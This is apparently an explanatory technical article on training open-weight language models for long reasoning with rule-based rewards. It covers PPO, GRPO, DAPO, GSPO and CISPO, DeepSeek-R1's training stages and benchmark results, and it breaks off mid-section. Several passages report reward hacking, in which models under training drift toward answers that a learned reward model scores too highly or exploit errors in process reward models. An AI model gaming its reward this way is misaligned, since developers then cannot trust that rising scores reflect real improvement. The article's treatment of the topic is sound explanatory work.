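# Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for long reasoning in open-weight language models: the training recipe, the effect of reward design on reasoning style, and the side effects

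## Language models, written-out reasoning and rewards given by a rule

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for improving a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, a short program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the correct attempts. Since late 2024, developers have used RLVR, mostly on mathematics, programming and science, to produce models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. The program usually checks only the final answer, so any effect of training on the length, wording and habits of the reasoning is indirect.

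### What the training starts from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same question asked ten times can give ten different answers, and reinforcement learning depends on this variation.

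Developers first train the network to continue text, using trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of mathematics, but it may follow an exam question with another exam question, as exam papers do, instead of answering it. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers.

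A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it is more likely to get a hard calculation right if it writes out intermediate results that it can use when producing later tokens. This written working is called a chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its model of the same name, notes that users could at first get a chain of thought just by adding worked examples or the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In a long chain of thought, which runs to thousands of tokens, the model also tries alternatives, backtracks and checks its work.

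Developers can teach such reasoning by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. DeepSeek objected that people have to write or check the solutions, which limits how many there are, and that a model trained to imitate human reasoning has little chance of finding better reasoning of its own. The second objection was a hypothesis when DeepSeek began this work. Many developers still begin with a "cold start", a short round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and then use reinforcement learning.

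### Rewarding the answers that check out

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the procedure to a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. If 5 of 16 rollouts on a question are correct, the update raises the probability of the tokens in those 5 and lowers the probability of those in the other 11. The two common algorithms for this step, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate whether a rollout did better than expected.

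Supervised fine-tuning usually goes over its examples once or twice, whereas RLVR, according to Lambert, can make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. RLVR also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. If all 16 rollouts are wrong, the model has no correct answer to learn from, which may be why the method became popular only with the stronger base models of about 2024 onwards.

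The score comes from a fixed program, called a rule-based reward. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must sum all primes below 20. It puts its answer, 77, inside a box, which is typesetting markup that a simple search pattern can find. The program extracts the number and returns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. The strict version gives 1 only if every test passes, while other versions give partial credit.

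The program that decides whether an answer is correct is the verifier. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote its output for a prompt *x* and an answer *y* as

v(x, y) = α if *y* is correct, and 0 otherwise,

and set α to 10 after pilot runs. Their training set held 29,946 prompts. About a quarter were school word problems from a collection called GSM8K and another quarter were competition problems from a collection called MATH. The remaining half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum number of words. A verifier therefore does not always need a reference answer. Thousands of different texts can satisfy a word count, and many different functions can pass the same tests.

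Most requests don't have a single right answer that a program can check. Explanations of opportunity cost, for example, can be more or less clear, complete and helpful. For these requests, developers use a reward model, which is a neural network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning that uses the reward model's score as the reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method behind most chat assistants.

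The network only estimates what people like, so a model under training can drift towards answers that the network scores too highly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. DeepSeek observed this in large training runs and used no neural reward models for reasoning problems. On one task, school word problems, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues also got better results from the rule's score alone than from adding a reward model's score to it.

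A reward model can also score either the whole answer or each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the standard definitions. An outcome reward model takes a question and a full solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model takes the question and the steps so far and estimates whether the next step is correct. Process reward models are attractive because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a final-answer check will still reward it.

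*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared reward models by having each pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Models trained on step-by-step labels, called process reward models, picked better than those trained on final answers, regardless of the amount of training data. But the solutions were already written, so no model was learning to write for a higher score. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a model trained to do so can exploit systematic errors in a process reward model, as in any other learned reward model. It therefore considers it risky to use such scores as the main reward.

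*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes scoring each step with fixed programs instead of a learned model. The programs check the step against a declared type of input and output. This suits steps with a formal structure, but ordinary mathematical prose seldom has one, and the usual rule-based reward for mathematics is still a single score for the whole answer.

### Counting successes

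Suppose a model answers the prime-number question ten times. Four answers are 77, three are 78 (the model counted 1 as a prime) and three are 58 (it left out 19).

Pass@1 is the share of problems that one sampled answer solves. Four of the ten answers to this problem are correct, so its estimated pass@1 is 40%. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of *k* sampled answers solves. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and only 6 of them contain no 77, so pass@5 is 97.6%. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer, here 77, which is correct, so the problem counts as solved. If the model had written 77 three times and 78 four times, the vote would have failed, but pass@5 would have been 91.7%.

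Pass@1 is the accuracy a user can expect from asking once. Pass@k shows whether the model can produce a correct answer in k attempts, but someone still has to pick it out from the wrong ones. Voting needs no answer key, but it works only when the right answer is also the most common one.

Three benchmarks come up constantly in this research.

| Benchmark | Contents | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
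| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination for strong high-school students; 15 problems per paper, two papers a year | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from the test part of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems | A number, fraction or formula |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | One of four options |

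Even with both papers from a year, AIME has so few problems that each is worth more than three percentage points, so a gain of a few points means little unless researchers average over many samples. Guessing almost never gives the right answer on AIME, but it scores 25% on GPQA Diamond, where a model can also pick the right letter for a bad reason. The Diamond questions are a more demanding subset of the 448 in GPQA. Experts with doctorates in the field score 65% on the full set, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*. To reduce noise in its scores, Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* test runs each question five times and averages over all 990 answers.

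The strongest models now score close to the maximum on these tests. On GPQA Diamond, the best scored 93 to 94% in June 2026, according to LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark data. The tests are still useful for comparing a smaller model before and after training, which is how most of the research uses them.

### From o1 to the open models of late 2026

Attempts to train on checked answers go back at least to 2022. Lambert's history includes STaR, in which a model learned from its own worked solutions when they led to the right answer, and several successors. These efforts either stayed small or improved mathematics at the cost of general ability. That changed with o1, a model OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning to the chain of thought on a large scale, and found that accuracy rose both with more training and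 with more time to reason on each question. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one sample and 83% by a vote among 64, while its predecessor GPT-4o had solved 12%. On GPQA Diamond, the same vote added less than a point to a score of 77%, which suggests that o1 usually made the same mistake each time it got a question wrong.

OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons. *Tülu 3* followed in November 2024 with public weights, data and code, and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Lambert recalls that the working name was "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which fitted badly because code tests and word counts involve no single true answer. The gains were modest. In the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network),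 the score rose from 84.3 to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7% on MATH. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so this was not yet training for long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained for long reasoning, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. DeepSeek published the weights and described the method, including a variant, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

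Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further, have since stayed a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and counted the days back to the first publicly available closed model with the same score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, almost exactly the time since o1 was announced. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

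These figures probably overstate how well the open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison over 17 benchmarks, found that they lag closed models by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Newer results from Amazon (2026) fit that pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. But on software tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scores 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6.

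Reinforcement learning is now a large part of the effort behind such models. Moonshot AI writes on its Kimi site that K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* that the American start-up Reflection AI ran the initial training of its open-weight model Beam for just under four weeks on 6,144 processors. The reinforcement learning then took four weeks on 10,500 processors of the same type and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

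For research on reasoning, access to a model's weights matters more than its lag behind closed models. Outsiders see only the finished version of a closed model, often without its full chain of thought. With public weights, researchers can train the base model with one change to the reward and compare the two results. They can also sample a thousand answers per problem before and after training, or read the probability the model assigned to each token. Without this access, it is very hard to determine whether training reduced the variety of a model's answers or where a habit came from.

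Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo and Tülu. These releases are the exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. DeepSeek-R1 also came without its training data. When a model released without this data does well on a set of mathematics problems, outsiders often cannot tell whether those problems, or close copies of them, were in the text its base model was first trained on.

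## How a right-or-wrong score changes the model: PPO and GRPO

A verifier returns one number for an answer that may run to 10,000 tokens, and training has to turn that number into a change in the model's parameters. It can do this because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Raising the log-probability of the whole answer therefore means raising the log-probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of *n* tokens with reward *R*, the simplest update moves the parameters in the direction

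R × (∇ log p₁ + ∇ log p₂ + … + ∇ log pₙ),

where pₜ is the probability of token *t* and ∇ log pₜ is the direction in which the parameters must change to raise log pₜ fastest. Every token gets the same multiplier, whether it belongs to the decisive substitution or is a comma.

If the reward is 1 or 0, this update only pushes probabilities up, and wrong answers have no effect. Practical methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would normally get on the question, and scale the update by the difference, called the advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token in question. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, so multiplying by the same number for every token produces pushes that cancel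 on average. A good baseline makes the update less noisy. Commas appear in both right and wrong answers, so over many rollouts the pushes on them largely cancel, while a step that occurs mainly in right answers becomes more likely.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets its baseline from a second network, while GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses the average score of several answers to the same question. Both use the same method to limit how far one batch of answers can move the model.

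### The probability ratio and clipping

Developers sample answers in large batches to keep their hardware busy, then split each batch into parts and make one update per part. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 parts. The model had already been updated 15 times before it learned from the last part, so it had become less likely to write some of those answers.

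Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had found that repeated updates on the same data often changed a model destructively. Their remedy starts from a ratio:

ρₜ = current probability of token *t* ÷ its probability when the model sampled it.

PPO maximises the average, over all tokens, of

min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ),

where Aₜ is the token's advantage, ε is typically 0.2, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Take a token with a positive advantage. Raising its probability increases the expression until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the expression is flat, and the token contributes nothing more to the update. A token with a negative advantage drops out in the same way once its probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If a token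 with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.7 of its old probability, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the update can still pull the token back up.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where an untrained controller scored 0 and the best run scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without any limit, the average was −0.39. The best version with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its probabilities away from their earlier values, averaged 0.74. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so these results are little help in choosing ε for a language model.

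In the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) updated the language model only once per batch of 8,192 answers, so the clip in their version of PPO never had any effect. Training went less well when they tried several updates per batch.

### The value model, λ and γ

PPO's baseline comes from the value model, a network that reads the question and the answer so far and predicts the final reward. It is usually about as large as the model in training. PPO combines its predictions with the actual reward by generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

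δₜ = rₜ + γ Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Vₜ is the prediction just before token *t*, and rₜ is the reward at that token, which is 0 for every token except the last. With γ = 1, δₜ is the change in the prediction when the model writes token *t*. The discount γ shrinks later rewards, and λ sets the weight of later δ values in the estimate.

When λ and γ are both 1, almost everything cancels:

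Aₜ = (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ) + (Vₜ₊₂ − Vₜ₊₁) + … + (R − Vₙ) = R − Vₜ.

The advantage is the reward minus the predicted reward. Suppose the value model predicts 0.3 before the model writes a useful factorisation and 0.8 after it, and the answer turns out correct, earning a reward of 1. The first token of the factorisation has an advantage of 0.7, and the first token after it has 0.2. PPO can therefore give more credit to the step that raised the predicted reward, which a single score for the whole answer cannot do.

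With λ = 0.95, a common default, the reward has little direct effect on tokens far from the end. It enters the sum only through the last δ, whose coefficient is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places before the end, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for a token 1,000 places before. The update for such a token depends almost entirely on changes in the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens.

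Learning from the value model's predictions would help if they were good, because it filters out luck later in the answer. In long reasoning they are often poor. DeepSeek points out that a model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a half-finished answer is a weak guide to the final score. The predictions can also be close to noise at the start of training, when the value model's output layer may hold random values, as it did for Hu and colleagues. With λ = 0.95, early tokens learn mostly from these predictions, so errors in them can push the update in a wrong direction on average. Setting λ = 1 avoids this because the predictions then serve only as a baseline, and their errors just add noise.

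DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 but came close with λ = 1. Hu and colleagues also found that PPO worked better with λ = 1. The training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8, while at 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer length became unstable. They also found that γ below 1 shortened the answers and held back final performance. The shortening is unsurprising, because at γ = 0.999 a reward 2,000 tokens away keeps only 14% of its value, so a model gains by finishing early.

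These results favour λ = 1 more clearly than they favour either algorithm. DeepSeek's main argument for GRPO is that PPO needs a second large network and extra runs to tune λ.

### Dropping the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally includes a KL penalty that holds the model near a reference model, usually its own starting point. GRPO originally kept it. If *p* is the current probability of a token and *u* its probability under the reference model, the penalty is

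β × ( u/p − log(u/p) − 1 ).

The expression in brackets is 0 when the two probabilities agree, 0.19 when the current model doubles the reference probability and 0.31 when it halves it. PPO implementations usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward at every token. DeepSeek notes that these penalties add up over a long answer and may therefore keep answers short. It instead put the penalty in the loss, set β to only 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps so that the model could keep changing.

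Others removed the penalty. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without each form of it. The version trained with neither form had the highest average on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, and its answers grew longest. Leaving out the KL term in the loss also worked best on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty may be unnecessary here because it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which a reward model is accurate, and a program that compares a final number with a reference does not have that limit. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

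### GRPO's group average

GRPO samples *G* answers to each question and takes their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Every token in answer *i* gets the advantage Aᵢ. GRPO averages PPO's clipped expression over the tokens of each answer and then over the group:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ),

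where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i*. The original version also subtracts the KL penalty.

With 2 of 8 answers correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Without dividing by the standard deviation (correct / wrong) |
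|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 / – |

The update strongly raises the probability of a rare right answer and strongly lowers that of a rare wrong one. The model learns equally little from a group of eight right answers and a group of eight wrong ones. Because of the division, the size of the reward doesn't matter. Rewards of 1 and 0, 1 and −1, or 10 and 0 (as in *Tülu 3*) would all give the advantages in the table.

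Dividing by the standard deviation also gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than they would otherwise have, though still less than evenly split ones. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. If a question's weight is measured roughly by adding up the sizes of its eight advantages, a question with 1 or 7 correct answers has 44% of the weight of an evenly split one without the division and 66% with it. The effect is larger in bigger groups. With 1 correct answer out of 64, the weight goes from 6% to 25%. The extra weight may help a model learn from a rare correct solution to a hard problem, but that solution may also be a lucky guess.

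Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by answer length; dividing by length affects how long answers become. Each answer's advantage is then its reward minus the group mean. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as in the older method RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each answer with the average of the others. In the group with 2 of 8 correct, a correct answer is 0.75 above the group mean and 0.857 above the mean of the other seven. In tests on a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as GRPO and wrote shorter wrong answers. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues instead normalised advantages over the whole batch, which keeps their scale steady without changing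 the balance between questions.

### DAPO's four changes

DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, to 47% on AIME 2024. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to the same model and reached only 30%. They raised this to 50% with four changes, and published the code and data.

One change raises the upper clipping limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before it drops out of the update. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore mainly holds back unlikely tokens, and the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Yu and colleagues raised the upper ε to 0.28 but left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let training push some tokens'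 probabilities towards zero. If a token rose to its limit in every batch, it would need about 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one. The looser limit also slows the loss of variety in the model's answers.

DeepSeek used a far looser clip in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. It set ε to 10, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold or fall by any amount before clipping. DeepSeek warns that a small ε drops many tokens from the update and a large one can make training unstable. A looser clip may partly explain why DeepSeek's own run on Qwen2.5-32B did better than other groups' runs with plain GRPO.

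As the model improves, more questions get only right answers, so a growing share of the batch has zero advantage. DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards questions that the model always or never solves and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with both right and wrong answers.

The other two changes concern long answers. GRPO gives each answer equal weight, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. DAPO instead gives every token in the group equal weight. It also treats answers that reach the length limit differently, first by ignoring them in training and then by adding a gradual penalty near the limit.

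Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another and scored each version on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts at the exam:

| Version, each including those above | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the limit | 36 |
| Looser upper clip | 38 |
| Gradual penalty near the limit | 41 |
| Equal weight per token | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

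The overall gain of 20 points is large, but the contribution of each change is less certain. The gains of one to three points are each smaller than one AIME problem, and adding the changes in a different order might divide the total differently. Equal weight per token added only one point, but Yu and colleagues kept it because it made training more stable. Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain. It requires more rollouts per step, but training took fewer steps, so the total time hardly changed.

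### GSPO and CISPO

Two other algorithms from 2025 change the ratio itself. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that GRPO misuses it. Weighting samples by a probability ratio is a standard way to correct for an outdated sampling distribution, but the correction works only on average over many samples. GRPO has one sample for each position in an answer, so on this argument the ratio mostly adds noise, and the noise builds up over long answers. Since the reward belongs to the whole answer, they use one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

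sᵢ = (ρᵢ₁ × ρᵢ₂ × … × ρᵢₙ)^(1/n).

GSPO replaces ρᵢₜ with sᵢ and clips entire answers. An average over thousands of tokens changes very little, so the clipping limits are close to 1, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. If one token in a 1,000-token answer doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, sᵢ is 1.0007. This is above the upper limit, so if the answer is correct, GSPO drops all 1,000 tokens from the update, whereas GRPO would drop only one. In the Qwen team's tests, GSPO dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster with the same amount of compute.

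The Qwen team wanted GSPO mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer. The probabilities of individual tokens then changed sharply, and GRPO trained properly only if the software recorded which experts had been active and made the model reuse them. This took extra memory and communication, and GSPO worked without it. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that using a single ratio for all tokens blurs the differences between them, and that the tight clipping GSPO often needs can slow learning.

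CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps a separate ratio for each token but stops dropping tokens. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on the company's model of that name, traces poor results with GRPO to words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait". They often mark the point where the reasoning changes course, and the base model gave them low probabilities. One update could raise such a word well past the clipping limit, and it then had no effect on the 15 updates that followed. DAPO's looser limit helped less than MiniMax had hoped. For each token, CISPO instead maximises

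[capped ρₜ] × Aₜ × log pₜ,

and treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. If "Wait" has gone from 0.01 to 0.03, its ratio is 3. PPO with ε = 0.2 would ignore it in a correct answer, while CISPO with a cap of 2 would give it a weight of 2. Lambert describes this as a trade of bias for variance, since the cap makes the correction slightly wrong but keeps extreme ratios from dominating. MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B with both methods, and CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the steps.

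CISPO still has a problem that *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes in PPO and GRPO. In a correct answer, a token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2, and one whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 has a ratio of 0.8. The token that has already risen therefore gets more weight, and the difference grows with each update. CISPO's cap limits this only for large ratios. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes a method whose weight is greatest at a ratio of 1 and declines smoothly on both sides. The weight can decline faster for wrong answers, because lowering one token's probability spreads that probability over many irrelevant tokens.

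### Which choices matter

Three teams have trained Qwen2.5-32B with different algorithms. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's model scored 47%, Hu and colleagues' PPO model 48.1% and DAPO 50%. These scores are within one problem of each other, and the teams also used different training problems. Plain GRPO scored 30% when Yu and colleagues ran it. An algorithm's name is evidently a poor guide to how well a run will go.

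A more controlled study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), varied one part of the recipe at a time and estimated the pass rate at which training would level off. That estimate was much higher for GSPO and CISPO than for DAPO's clipped loss. CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training, and the study adopted it. However, DAPO's method of averaging the loss, in which each question contributes equally, worked best. CISPO's capped weights have since become a standard baseline, used for example in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026).

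GSPO may work for a different reason than the one originally given for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with GSPO, then again with the same clipping of whole answers but without the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This single preliminary experiment suggests that GSPO works because it leaves out answers whose probability has moved too far, and that weighting the remaining answers by the ratio adds little.

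One of the largest effects came from numerical precision rather than the loss. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and small rounding differences can make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. MiniMax found a correlation of only about 0.9 between the two programs' probabilities, and its model's reward did not grow. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and training then worked. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the same fix raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

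## Complete training runs, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero to the open recipes of 2026

In addition to a loss function, developers choose a base model, a prompt, a set of problems, a reward, a limit on answer length and a number of training steps. Most later runs either copy DeepSeek-R1-Zero's choices or deliberately change them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and did no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. To get answers from the base model, DeepSeek put each problem into a short template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant first thinks the problem through and then answers, with the thinking and the answer in separate pairs of tags. DeepSeek didn't tell the model to check its work or try alternatives, because it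 wanted to see whether the model would start doing so for the reward alone. The reward was one score for a correct final answer plus another for using the tags.

The problems, as *DeepSeek-R1* lists them, covered four subjects:

| Subject | Problems | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation |
| Programming | 17,000 | A program that passes hidden tests |
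| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number |

DeepSeek left out proofs because a program cannot easily judge them. It also included 8,000 tasks in which the model had to fix a real bug from GitHub, and used unit tests to check the fix.

Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes over the training data, but the run drew about 333,000 questions, counting repeats, which is roughly four passes over the problems in DeepSeek's list above. Either the full training set was larger than that list or the number of passes is wrong.

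DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit to 65,536. Both accuracy and average length jumped. Part of the jump in accuracy probably required no learning. An answer that hits the limit before reaching a result scores 0, so a higher limit immediately allows some attempts that were on the right track to finish.

Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, reported 71.0%, possibly from an earlier point in training. It also reported 86.7% for a majority vote among 64 answers. DeepSeek added the problem counts, most of the settings and the cost only in the revised version. On MATH, where problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, the model soon solved 90 to 95% of those at levels 1 to 3. Most of the later progress came at level 5, where accuracy rose from about 55% to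 90%.

Some of these problems may have been in the base model's training text, which extends to July 2024, several months after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, including about six million in mathematics, and took its mathematics training problems from competitions before 2023. It acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. Familiar problems could raise the scores both before and after training, so the 62-point gain is better evidence of the effect of training than the final score.

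The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors, or 101,000 processor-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $202,000, excluding the cost of training the base model and of trial runs on a smaller one.

### Four more stages for DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The model was also poor at writing and other tasks that its training had not covered. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained DeepSeek-R1 in four stages, two of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning. The scores after each stage, in percent, show what that stage contributed. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

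| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| After the final reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

For the cold start, DeepSeek sampled long solutions from R1-Zero, kept several thousand that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3, its existing chat model, polish the wording. People checked the results. The January version justified this stage as a way to avoid an unstable start to reinforcement learning and improve performance. The revised version calls the motive mainly "product-driven". The AIME scores fit the second account better, because the cold-started model was 19 points behind R1-Zero before its own reinforcement learning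 and still behind afterwards. On programming, it was ahead at both stages.

The second stage repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate several answers to each of a large set of problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. For some problems that no rule could check, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. About half of the combined set was mathematics and a quarter was code. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on this set and discarded the second-stage weights.

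The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It used the reward models only in the final 400 steps, because longer training on their scores led to reward hacking. Most of the late gain on AlpacaEval came from this stage.

After all four stages, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, a difference of about half a problem. The main benefits of the stages were readable reasoning, better code and a model that people could use for ordinary requests. They took 46,000 processor-hours, including 5,000 to produce the fine-tuning examples, which brings the total for both models to 147,000 hours, or $294,000.

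### Three runs on one smaller base model

Few outsiders could train a 671-billion-parameter model, so most comparisons use Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek ran its own recipe on this model for more than 10,000 steps. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu and colleagues started from the same base model and tried to simplify the recipe.

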